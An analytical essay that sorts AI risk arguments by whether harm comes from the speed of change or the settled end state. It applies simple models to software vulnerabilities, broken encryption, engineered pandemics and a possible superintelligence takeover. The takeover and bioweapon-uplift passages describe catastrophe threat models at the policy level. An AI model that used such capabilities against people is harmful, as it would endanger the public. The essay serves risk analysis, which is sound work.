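# Sorting AI risk arguments by whether they rest on the speed of change or on where things settle

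## What separates a speed argument from an end-state argument

According to speed arguments, artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because it will change the world faster than people, firms and governments can respond. According to end-state arguments, the danger is that the world will settle into a bad condition once AI is everywhere, however long that takes. Floods illustrate the difference. If a river floods a town overnight, people drown because the water reaches the houses before the evacuation buses do. If the same water rose over two weeks, it would damage property but kill almost nobody. In contrast, a storm could flood a town below sea level in any year, however slowly the town was built and however well its people know the sea and maintain their pumps.

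The remedies differ too. Extra time would have saved the people by the river, but it won't help the town below the sea unless somebody raises the wall or moves the houses. Collections of AI risk arguments, such as the list of ten by the research group AI Impacts, do not sort them by whether they rest on speed or on the end state, and the field has no standard vocabulary for this distinction. The terms and tests below are provisional, though they draw heavily on older distinctions.

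### Three kinds of argument, two tests

A *speed argument* concerns a harm that would largely disappear if the same changes came slowly enough. An *end-state argument* concerns a harm that would remain, or keep recurring, after everyone has had time to adapt. In a *path-dependent argument*, the speed or order of change determines which of several lasting end states the world reaches. These labels apply to arguments, not technologies, so a single technology can appear in all three kinds.

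The *slowing test* is to imagine the same technologies arriving more slowly and leading to the same end state, then check whether the harm shrinks. Only the technologies slow down, while responders such as legislatures and security teams keep working at their usual speed. If ten years of AI progress took thirty but responders also worked at a third of their old speed, only the dates would change. Many real disputes are about whether responders can make progress independently of the technology, since some defences may only become possible once the dangerous technology exists for people to study.

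The *settling test* is whether a harm would remain after all adjustment is complete. Adjustment is complete when the world reaches an *equilibrium*, a state that no participant can improve on by acting alone and that therefore tends to persist. This state can still be a bad one. Families stay in the town below sea level because the jobs and schools are there, and each would lose by leaving alone, even if all of them would prefer the same town on a hill. Past losses do not count, because the test concerns only the condition in which the world ends up. The river town lost people to floods in the past, but the harm does not remain if the town now has sirens and enough buses to prevent further deaths.

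Two yes-or-no tests give four results:

| Does slowing shrink the harm? | Is the harm there after settling? | Result | Flood example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Speed argument | Water that outruns the buses |
| No | Yes | End-state argument | The town below sea level |
| Yes | Yes | Path-dependent argument | Hasty rebuilding on the flood plain |
| No | No | Fixed toll | Moving a hundred houses uphill |

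To illustrate the third row, suppose the river rises over twenty years. People gradually move to higher ground, shops follow them, and the old quarter empties. If the river rises overnight instead, the survivors need roofs by winter, so they rebuild on the old foundations, and ten years later nobody can afford to leave. Where the town settles depends on how fast the river rises. In the fourth row, moving a hundred houses takes the same total work whether it is done in one year or fifty, and then the work is over. Such a fixed burden can be large, but slowing down only spreads it out without reducing it.

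The settling test is hard to apply to extinction because nobody would be left to adjust. It makes sense to treat extinction as a lasting end state and sort arguments about it by the slowing test alone. If a slower approach would make extinction less likely, the argument is path-dependent. If the odds are the same at any pace, it is an end-state argument, even if the extinction itself would be sudden.

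Most published arguments also combine several harms, and the tests work better on one harm at a time. A worker who loses a job to a machine may spend two difficult years looking for another and then earn a permanently lower wage. Slower automation could prevent the long search without raising the later wage.

### State risk and step risk

The best-known older distinction is between *state risk*, which builds up for as long as one stays in a given condition, and *step risk*, also called transition risk, which comes from passing from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to chapter 14 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry also cites an earlier mention in Beckstead's 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far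 future* and refers readers to chapter 7 of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). All three works concern *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin.

Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk, because a hit becomes more likely the longer humanity stays on one planet without a way to deflect them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk. The danger jumps at that moment and then stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent later ones.

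Step risk differs from speed risk, though people do confuse the two. According to the EA Forum, the risk of a transition does not normally depend on how long the transition lasts, so there is no presumption for or against postponing or prolonging it. A person who must pull the trigger once in Russian roulette, for example, faces the same odds whether they pull it quickly or slowly, today or next year. In an interview with Ord, the writer Andy Fitch described state risks as those needing a response "as fast as possible" and transition risks as those needing sustainable management. His description suggests that slower steps are safer, which the definition of transition risk does not support.

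Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this precise in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They hold safety policy fixed and assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to the speed of technological development raised to some power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the years civilization spends on any given stretch of technology, so the total risk over that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

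At ζ = 1 the two effects cancel and speed makes no difference, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous if many run at once, so going faster adds risk, while below 1 going faster reduces it. In slides for the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a frontier virology lab and an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as examples of transition risk, but neither example establishes the value of ζ. Anyone who bases a speed argument on a step risk must also show that ζ is above 1 or that extra time would make each step safer.

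An argument for stopping permanently is usually an argument about the end state. The slowing test holds the end state fixed, so it can't measure the benefit of never reaching it. In the roulette model, a civilization that stops for good before a dangerous experiment never runs it, so a permanent halt lowers the total risk, while a delay leaves it unchanged.

Some writers give reasons why time should matter to a step. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's chapter 14, a stock of spare computer hardware could speed up the passage from human-level AI to far stronger AI, leaving less opportunity to respond along the way. McAleese looks instead at the time before the step, and guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each further year of research on making such systems safe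 would lower that chance by about one percentage point. McAleese says the numbers are rough, but in this estimate delay lowers the risk only through safety research. If that research stalled, or nobody used the extra years, the risk would be as high in 2060 as in 2022.

Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, draws the same conclusion from a graph of humanity's chance of surviving to each future date. A transition risk appears on the graph as a single vertical drop. The date of the drop doesn't affect humanity's chance of being alive long afterwards, unless the size of the drop changes with the date or the drop alters the danger that follows it.

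State risk is closer to the end-state side but doesn't fully match it, because a state can be temporary, and the remedy may then be to leave it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology and eventually falls towards zero, faster progress lowers the total risk, because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level. Slowing down would then increase the harm, which a yes-or-no reading of the slowing test would miss. Formal models of the best pace for AI balance this added risk from waiting against the gains from preparation. For instance, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) replaces the roulette comparison with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

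End-state arguments also cover harms that don't depend on a future disaster, such as a permanent fall in wages, where the lasting condition is itself the harm. Many cases involve both a step and a state. Inventing the atomic bomb was a step, and living with thousands of bombs has been a state ever since, with its own yearly chance of war.

An earlier, less familiar version of this distinction covers benefits as well as dangers. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), separates "speeding up development", which brings the same future sooner, from "trajectory changes", which lead to a different future. The slowing test applies this distinction to harm, but considers slowing development instead of speeding it up.

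### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two paths to existential catastrophe from AI. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's ability to recover until a triggering event, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the second path to a frog in slowly heating water.

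Whether a catastrophe is decisive or accumulative doesn't determine whether the argument for it rests on speed or on the end state. A sudden takeover by a superintelligence is decisive, but it could be just as likely after fifty years of careful progress as after five if the problem is the goals such systems are bound to have. The argument for it would then rest on the end state. An accumulative catastrophe can depend on speed, since small disruptions may pile up only because they come faster than people can repair the damage. Kasirzadeh's diagram draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial local recoveries, but its time axis has no units. The accumulative hypothesis as stated doesn't specify whether each recovery finishes before the next disruption, which depends on pace.

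Kasirzadeh's main thought experiment, a scenario set in 2040, combines both kinds of argument. In its economic strand, firms have deployed AI rapidly and with little management since the late 2020s, and nearly 40% of the jobs of the early 2020s have disappeared. Much of that harm might shrink if the same changes took longer. In its surveillance strand, people censor themselves because they believe someone may always be watching. More time to adapt would not help here, because the harm is complete once people have fully adjusted to the surveillance.

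### When slowing down reduces harm

Speed arguments rest on *adaptation lag*, the time between the arrival of a danger and a working response to it. Even if lag is bad and fast change brings more of it, it does not follow that fast change is worse, as a small model shows.

Suppose AI will bring a hundred new dangers, and responders need one year to answer each. One danger left open for one year counts as one *danger-year* of harm. The total is 100 danger-years whether all the dangers arrive in the first year or one arrives each year for a century. Lag alone therefore causes the same total harm at any pace, so the slowing test shows no benefit from slowing down.

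Now suppose the responders can take on only five dangers a year. Each still needs a year of work, and the rest wait. Ten dangers arrive every year for ten years, so five join the queue each year and 50 are waiting by the tenth. Then the arrivals stop, and the queue shrinks by five a year until it clears in year 20. Summed over the years, the queue adds 500 danger-years of waiting to the original 100, which makes the total harm six times that of the first version. If the same hundred dangers arrive at five a year over twenty years, none has to wait, so there is no extra harm, and the responders still finish in year 20.

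If N dangers arrive at a rate of a per year and responders can handle only c per year, with c below a, the total wait is (N²/2) × (1/c − 1/a) danger-years. With 100 dangers and a capacity of five a year, the wait is 750 danger-years if twenty arrive each year and 950 if all arrive in the first year, so a fivefold faster rate adds only about a quarter. Slowing arrivals from ten a year to five eliminates the queue, and slowing them further to two has no added benefit. Doubling capacity to ten a year also eliminates the queue when arrivals stay at ten. The wait grows with the square of N, so twice as many dangers at the same pace mean four times the waiting.

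Limited capacity is one of three conditions under which slowing down helps. Another is that harms compound, so that two open dangers do more than twice the damage of one. If responders are again unlimited, ten arrivals a year keep ten dangers open at any time for ten years, while five a year keep five open for twenty, so the number of danger-years is the same. But if yearly damage grows with the square of the number open at once, the totals are 10² × 10 = 1,000 and 5² × 20 = 500, so slowing halves the harm. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with ζ equal to 2. Kasirzadeh has roughly this in mind when describing how disruptions in markets, politics and the military feed one another.

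The remaining condition is that work on a response can start before the danger arrives. Suppose each danger is visible in a prototype six months before it arrives, and responders begin at once. If the response takes a year, that leaves six months of exposure to each danger, or 50 danger-years for all hundred. If the same developments take twice as long, the warning grows to twelve months, the response is ready when the danger arrives, and there is no exposure. If nobody can start until the danger arrives, the slower pace does not reduce exposure.

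For the gravest dangers, the only condition that matters is that the response exists before the danger arrives. Ord observed in the interview with Fitch that existential risks rule out learning by trial and error, because there is no second try. A one-year lag in responding is tolerable for a software flaw but not for something that could end civilization, so a model that adds up years of danger no longer describes the problem.

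An example in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper shows that the speed of technology can matter a great deal when safety work advances at its own pace. In the example, the yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1+t)², that improves with the passage of time alone. If technology grows as the square root of (1+t), the danger fades quickly enough for civilization to have about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1+t) to the power 1.5, the danger still falls every year, but too slowly, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Where safety policy instead responds well to wealth and technology, the same paper finds that faster progress usually lowers the total risk. Which case fits AI is an empirical question that depends on how much of the protective work needs only time and people, and how much has to wait for the technology itself.

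### A danger that stays

The town below the sea needs different arithmetic. Let p be the chance of disaster in any one year and T the number of years. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself T times, and the chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000, which comes to less than 0.12% over a millennium.

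Delay barely reduces this kind of risk. If the town's founders wait ten years to build, the chance of disaster by the end of the millennium falls from 63.2% to 62.9%. If they instead raise the wall and halve the yearly risk to 0.05%, it falls to 39%. Sandberg adds that cutting a standing risk early does more good than an equal cut later, because it covers more years.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, so people who hold end-state arguments need to show that adaptation won't keep pushing the yearly risk down. If a risk of 0.1% halves every century, the chance that disaster *ever* comes is about 18%, however long the town stands. The risk might also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the danger of extinction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that steady exponential growth in consumption raises the yearly risk by a constant amount each year. Trammell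 and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk will fall because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. They also concede the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people who believe humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without much defence. Their own case for it assumes a planner who chooses safety policy optimally, and there may be no such planner in an equilibrium where each party does the best it can alone.

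## Software flaws and broken encryption

The people who maintain a program can fix a flaw in it permanently. Once a computer runs the fixed version, attackers can no longer use that flaw, however skilled they become. The human body, by contrast, has weaknesses to disease that nobody can remove. AI has made software flaws much easier to find, and the fear is that attackers will use them before computers are patched. Most of that danger would disappear if the same flaws were found slowly enough, so software security is the clearest candidate for an argument that rests purely on speed. Encryption looks similar because people can replace a broken cipher with a sound one, but they can't take back messages they have already sent using the old one.

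### From discovery to installation

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as handing over private files. A researcher who finds one checks that it is real and reports it privately to the program's maintainers. They confirm the report, write a correction (a *patch*), test it and release it. The flaw usually also gets a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVEs. The patch doesn't protect anyone until the people who run the program install it, which may take one night for a browser user and several months for a hospital.

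Attackers can exploit a flaw both before and after a patch is released. A flaw the maintainers don't yet know about is a *zero-day*, and an attacker who finds it can use it freely. Once the patch is released, the flaw becomes an *n-day*, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see where the mistake was. Releasing patches sooner shortens the time a flaw remains a zero-day, but it doesn't protect users who install them late.

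Researchers who find a software flaw normally set a deadline for publishing it, to push maintainers to fix it. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports it makes in January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. Anthropic says neither is still true, since models can help write patches and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. It will also release full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45, which leaves users less time to install the patch. It concedes that vendors can't always move that quickly when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a shared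 technical specification, and it will agree separate timetables for those cases.

### The backlog in 2026

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI site. Another tally, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of CVEs and that this share is stable. If so, the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total.

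The share of published flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of danger anyway. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software exploitation, does not calculate it, because the published count has grown partly as a result of the CVE programme letting more organizations issue numbers. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that cataloguers have been clearing old backlogs and that there is more software to search.

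Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a flood of new zero-days. They think AI may be making it easier to analyse patches and attack people who haven't installed them. If so, much of the present danger comes after a patch is released, when better bug-finding doesn't help.

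The lag also shows up earlier in the process, in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected organizations access to the company's Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic reports some findings to open-source projects and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of the ledger by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. Garrity's own post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), reports that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added 11,813 findings, many of them still unpublished, and recorded 15 more fixes.

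At 15 fixes every eight weeks, maintainers would need almost fifty years to clear the reported flaws. Actual progress is probably much faster. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and by 30 November EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that 629 of 5,087 findings had been patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

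Many reported flaws also turn out to be harmless. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had judged 25 of 34 Glasswing reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic.

Even a harmless report takes someone time to check, and that time is scarce. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It also reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The number of people who can check reports did not grow nearly as fast. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability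 discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* also identifies human capacity to verify, coordinate and patch as the constraint.

This is the overloaded queue of the backlog model, in which slowing arrivals reduces total harm, so the slowing test gives a fairly clear yes for existing flaws. The answer would be less clear if AI did most of the checking and patching, because slower AI would then also mean slower repairs. Models already help write patches, but someone still has to decide whether to accept a patch and when to restart the hospital's servers.

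### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. These problems let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. If someone finds an efficient way to solve one of them, every system that relies on that problem loses its protection at once.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the codes that internet security relies on. Because these are faults in the mathematics itself, they have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the findings were no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no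 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. But the statement doesn't give a date by which the weaknesses could become a threat, and outsiders can't estimate one without the methods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already issued replacement standards, called *post-quantum* standards, which rest on problems that experts expect to be hard even for a quantum computer. According to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses do not affect these standards. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed US government guidance to move to the new standards as soon as possible.

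Moving to new encryption takes a long time because an organization has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including in products it bought from others. Both ends of a connection must support the new method, and equipment with the old one built into its chips may need replacing. The new keys are also bigger, which matters for small devices and slow networks. A public key in ML-KEM, the NIST standard for agreeing on keys, takes 1,184 bytes at a common security level, compared with 32 for a widely used older scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migrations several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Evidently, part of the delay was because migration wasn't a high priority, at least for companies with plenty of money and engineers.

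The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years an organization needs to migrate, and z the years until someone can break the old code. The organization is in trouble if

x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing the old code takes 7 years (y), and the old code will be broken in 12 years (z). A message sent under the old code at the end of year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an eavesdropper can store it and read it in year 12, five years too early. A message sent at the end of year 3 is exposed for only one year, and messages sent in the first two years stay secret for as long as they need to. The organization therefore starts sending messages that will be exposed too early at the end of year 2, when the old code still has ten years left before it is broken.

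Nothing would leak early if the break came in year 17 with the other numbers unchanged, or if migration took two years instead of seven. But if z is 8, even an organization that migrates today is too late to protect the ten-year secrets it sent this morning, because no patch can protect a copy that an eavesdropper has already stored. Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, are usually easier to protect. A forger needs the code to be broken at the time of the forgery, so for most signatures only y and z matter, and a seven-year migration would finish before a break in year 12.

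AI makes z harder to predict. Engineers can track the progress of quantum computers, but a mathematical discovery can cut z from twelve years to one without warning. The two companies restricted access to their findings to give defenders a head start, which writers on AI policy call an adaptation buffer. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good objection to a halt by American laboratories alone, but it does not affect the slowing test, in which everyone makes the discoveries more slowly.

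The harm ends once everyone has migrated and the last old secret has expired, provided the new codes hold. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme still being considered for standardization. No production system was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones and can discard the weak candidates before adopting any.

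Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems, or that we live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which people who already share a key can communicate secretly but strangers cannot securely agree on one over an open line. In that world the loss of privacy would be permanent however slowly the change came, so the argument from encryption would be an end-state argument. The attack on HAWK is weak evidence that we live in such a world, since cryptographers often break candidate schemes and the NIST standards have so far survived.

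### Whether defenders win in the end

In August, Anthropic joined OpenAI and more than 100 other companies in an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare and a "limited window" to strengthen their defences. In November, Anthropic wrote that it remained optimistic that better models would help defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. Both positions can be right if the coming years are dangerous and later ones are safer, but Anthropic's optimism is not an argument that later years will be safer.

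Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, supply one. They imagine a system with N undiscovered flaws. An attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defenders enough to find D, each searching at random. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defenders have missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

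Suppose N is 100 and both sides always make the same effort. When each finds 20 flaws, the defenders have missed 80% of the attacker's 20, which leaves 16 zero-days. The number peaks at 25, when each side finds 50 flaws, and falls to zero when both find everything. Growing investment therefore favours attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call *OD-scaling*, for "offensive-then-defensive". They also find it in ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to fill them. They doubt that it holds for missile defence, because a ship can't fill the sky with interceptors.

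The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that relaxing the first assumption helps defenders, since a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. Anthropic's report that AI models increasingly find the same flaws is therefore good news, but only if defenders act on what they find. If 4,866 reports are waiting for a maintainer, an attacker whose AI model finds the same flaws can still exploit those flaws.

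To see how much this matters, we can extend the model by assuming that defenders fix only a fraction f of the flaws they find, and that the attacker can use every unfixed flaw it has found. When each side finds *a* flaws, the attacker has a × (1 − f × a/N) usable ones.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|
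| 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 80 | 16 | 54 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

In the last column, better search tools keep helping attackers until every flaw has been found. The attacker's total stops rising when *a* reaches N/(2f), which is more than the total number of flaws if f is below one half. Defenders then catch up only by fixing a larger share.

Slowing down would help because f rises with time, as maintainers work through their queues and users install updates. The speed argument about software depends on this patching lag. Without the lag, the danger would depend only on how good the search tools were, and OD-scaling would be a reason to hurry. Slower progress would then just prolong the dangerous middle period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster progress.

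Some devices will never get a patch, because the manufacturer has closed, the owner has forgotten the device or nobody can switch it off. In the first week of September 2026, the decoy machines behind Zero Day Clock's data recorded attackers trying flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. These attempts suggest that attackers expect to find unpatched machines seven to nine years after a flaw is published, though they don't show that break-ins succeed, and some may come from old attack programs that nobody has turned off. AI may make matters worse for the owners. A skilled attacker had little reason to spend time on an old router in a village clinic, but an automated attacker can try every such router in the country at little cost. If no patch will ever come, slower progress would not help the clinic much, so this part of the harm comes from the end state rather than the speed of change.

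Programmers also add new flaws while others are removing old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the long run to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws and outpace the introduction of new ones. The number of flaws open at any time is the number introduced each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If programmers introduce 1,000 a year and each lasts three months, 250 are open at once. Cutting the lifetime to a week reduces that to about 19, but if the world also writes ten times as much software of the same quality, the number rises to about 190. Help Net Security advises planning around the growth in vulnerable products more than the count of bugs, which suggests that this is already a practical concern.

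Such a stock of open flaws existed long before AI, and it is uncertain whether AI will enlarge or shrink it. Maintainers can run the same search tools on new code before they release it, which would prevent some flaws from ever reaching users. They can also reduce the *attack surface* by removing features that outsiders can reach but few people need. Deleting that code also removes its undiscovered flaws and the need to keep patching it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its Claude model for this purpose in 25 open-source projects, and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that reducing the attack surface is "the one thing that reliably works".

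## Engineered pandemics

Like the argument about software, the argument about engineered pandemics is that AI gives attackers better tools. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), AI shortens the time it takes to develop capabilities that once required years of specialized expertise and expensive laboratories. But nobody can patch the human body the way maintainers patch a program. In the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where f is the share of known flaws that defenders fix, this is like setting f close to zero, so better searching helps only the attacker. If defenders have no way to catch up, the argument is an end-state argument.

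In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that pathogens spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing huge numbers of people very quickly. He has some hope that defenders can keep up with AI-led cyberattacks but is less hopeful about biology, though he concedes that future technology could shift the balance.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

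*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the general version of this worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*.

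In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

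If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one team has to succeed. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim it is true.

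Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is defined by a level of technology, regardless of how fast the world reaches it. A vulnerability begins when people discover the dangerous capability and ends when protection becomes affordable or people lose the capability. If protection is impossible, the vulnerability is permanent. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones and agrees that a short delay can help. But he says this is no solution if destruction still has the advantage over protection once technology is mature.

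The only general remedy Nick Bostrom finds is much stronger policing and global governance. His most extreme example is requiring everyone to wear a camera and microphone. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP, but a government could also use it to make a tyranny permanent.

### Many people with a small chance each

Suppose 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The yearly chance that at least one of them does is

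1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Over fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe comes to about 39%. Delay changes little in the long run. If the 10,000 people gain the ability ten years later, the chance over two centuries falls only from 87% to 85%. The number of people matters far more. If a million people have the ability, the chance is 63% in the first year alone.

AI could enlarge the group of people able to release a plague and change who is in it. Amodei argues that the ability and the desire to kill on a large scale rarely occur in the same person today, because somebody skilled enough to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality. An AI model that guides novices through the work would give the same ability to people with none of these. The average chance that a member of the group would release a plague could then rise along with the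 size of the group.

Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would devastate civilization if they could, would lower the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. A new technology might let one person kill a million people, or everyone alive. Suppose the world has 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on upwards. Ten thousand attackers are enough in four of these ranges and 5,000 are enough in about 3.7, so halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by only about 7.5%.

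The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower. Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people may want to use biological weapons, which take months of patience, could infect the attacker and are hard to aim at chosen victims. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks, which gives this objection some support. But even a 1% yearly risk would leave a 78% chance of no catastrophe in 25 years, so the absence of one is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

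### How much AI helps a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives novices practical laboratory skills. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

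Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure. But the AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this.

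So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, though neither had authority over the design. The biggest limitation now is that the models tested are more than a year old.

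*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skills. In that case, laboratory work is still a barrier, but better instruction or automated equipment could lower it.

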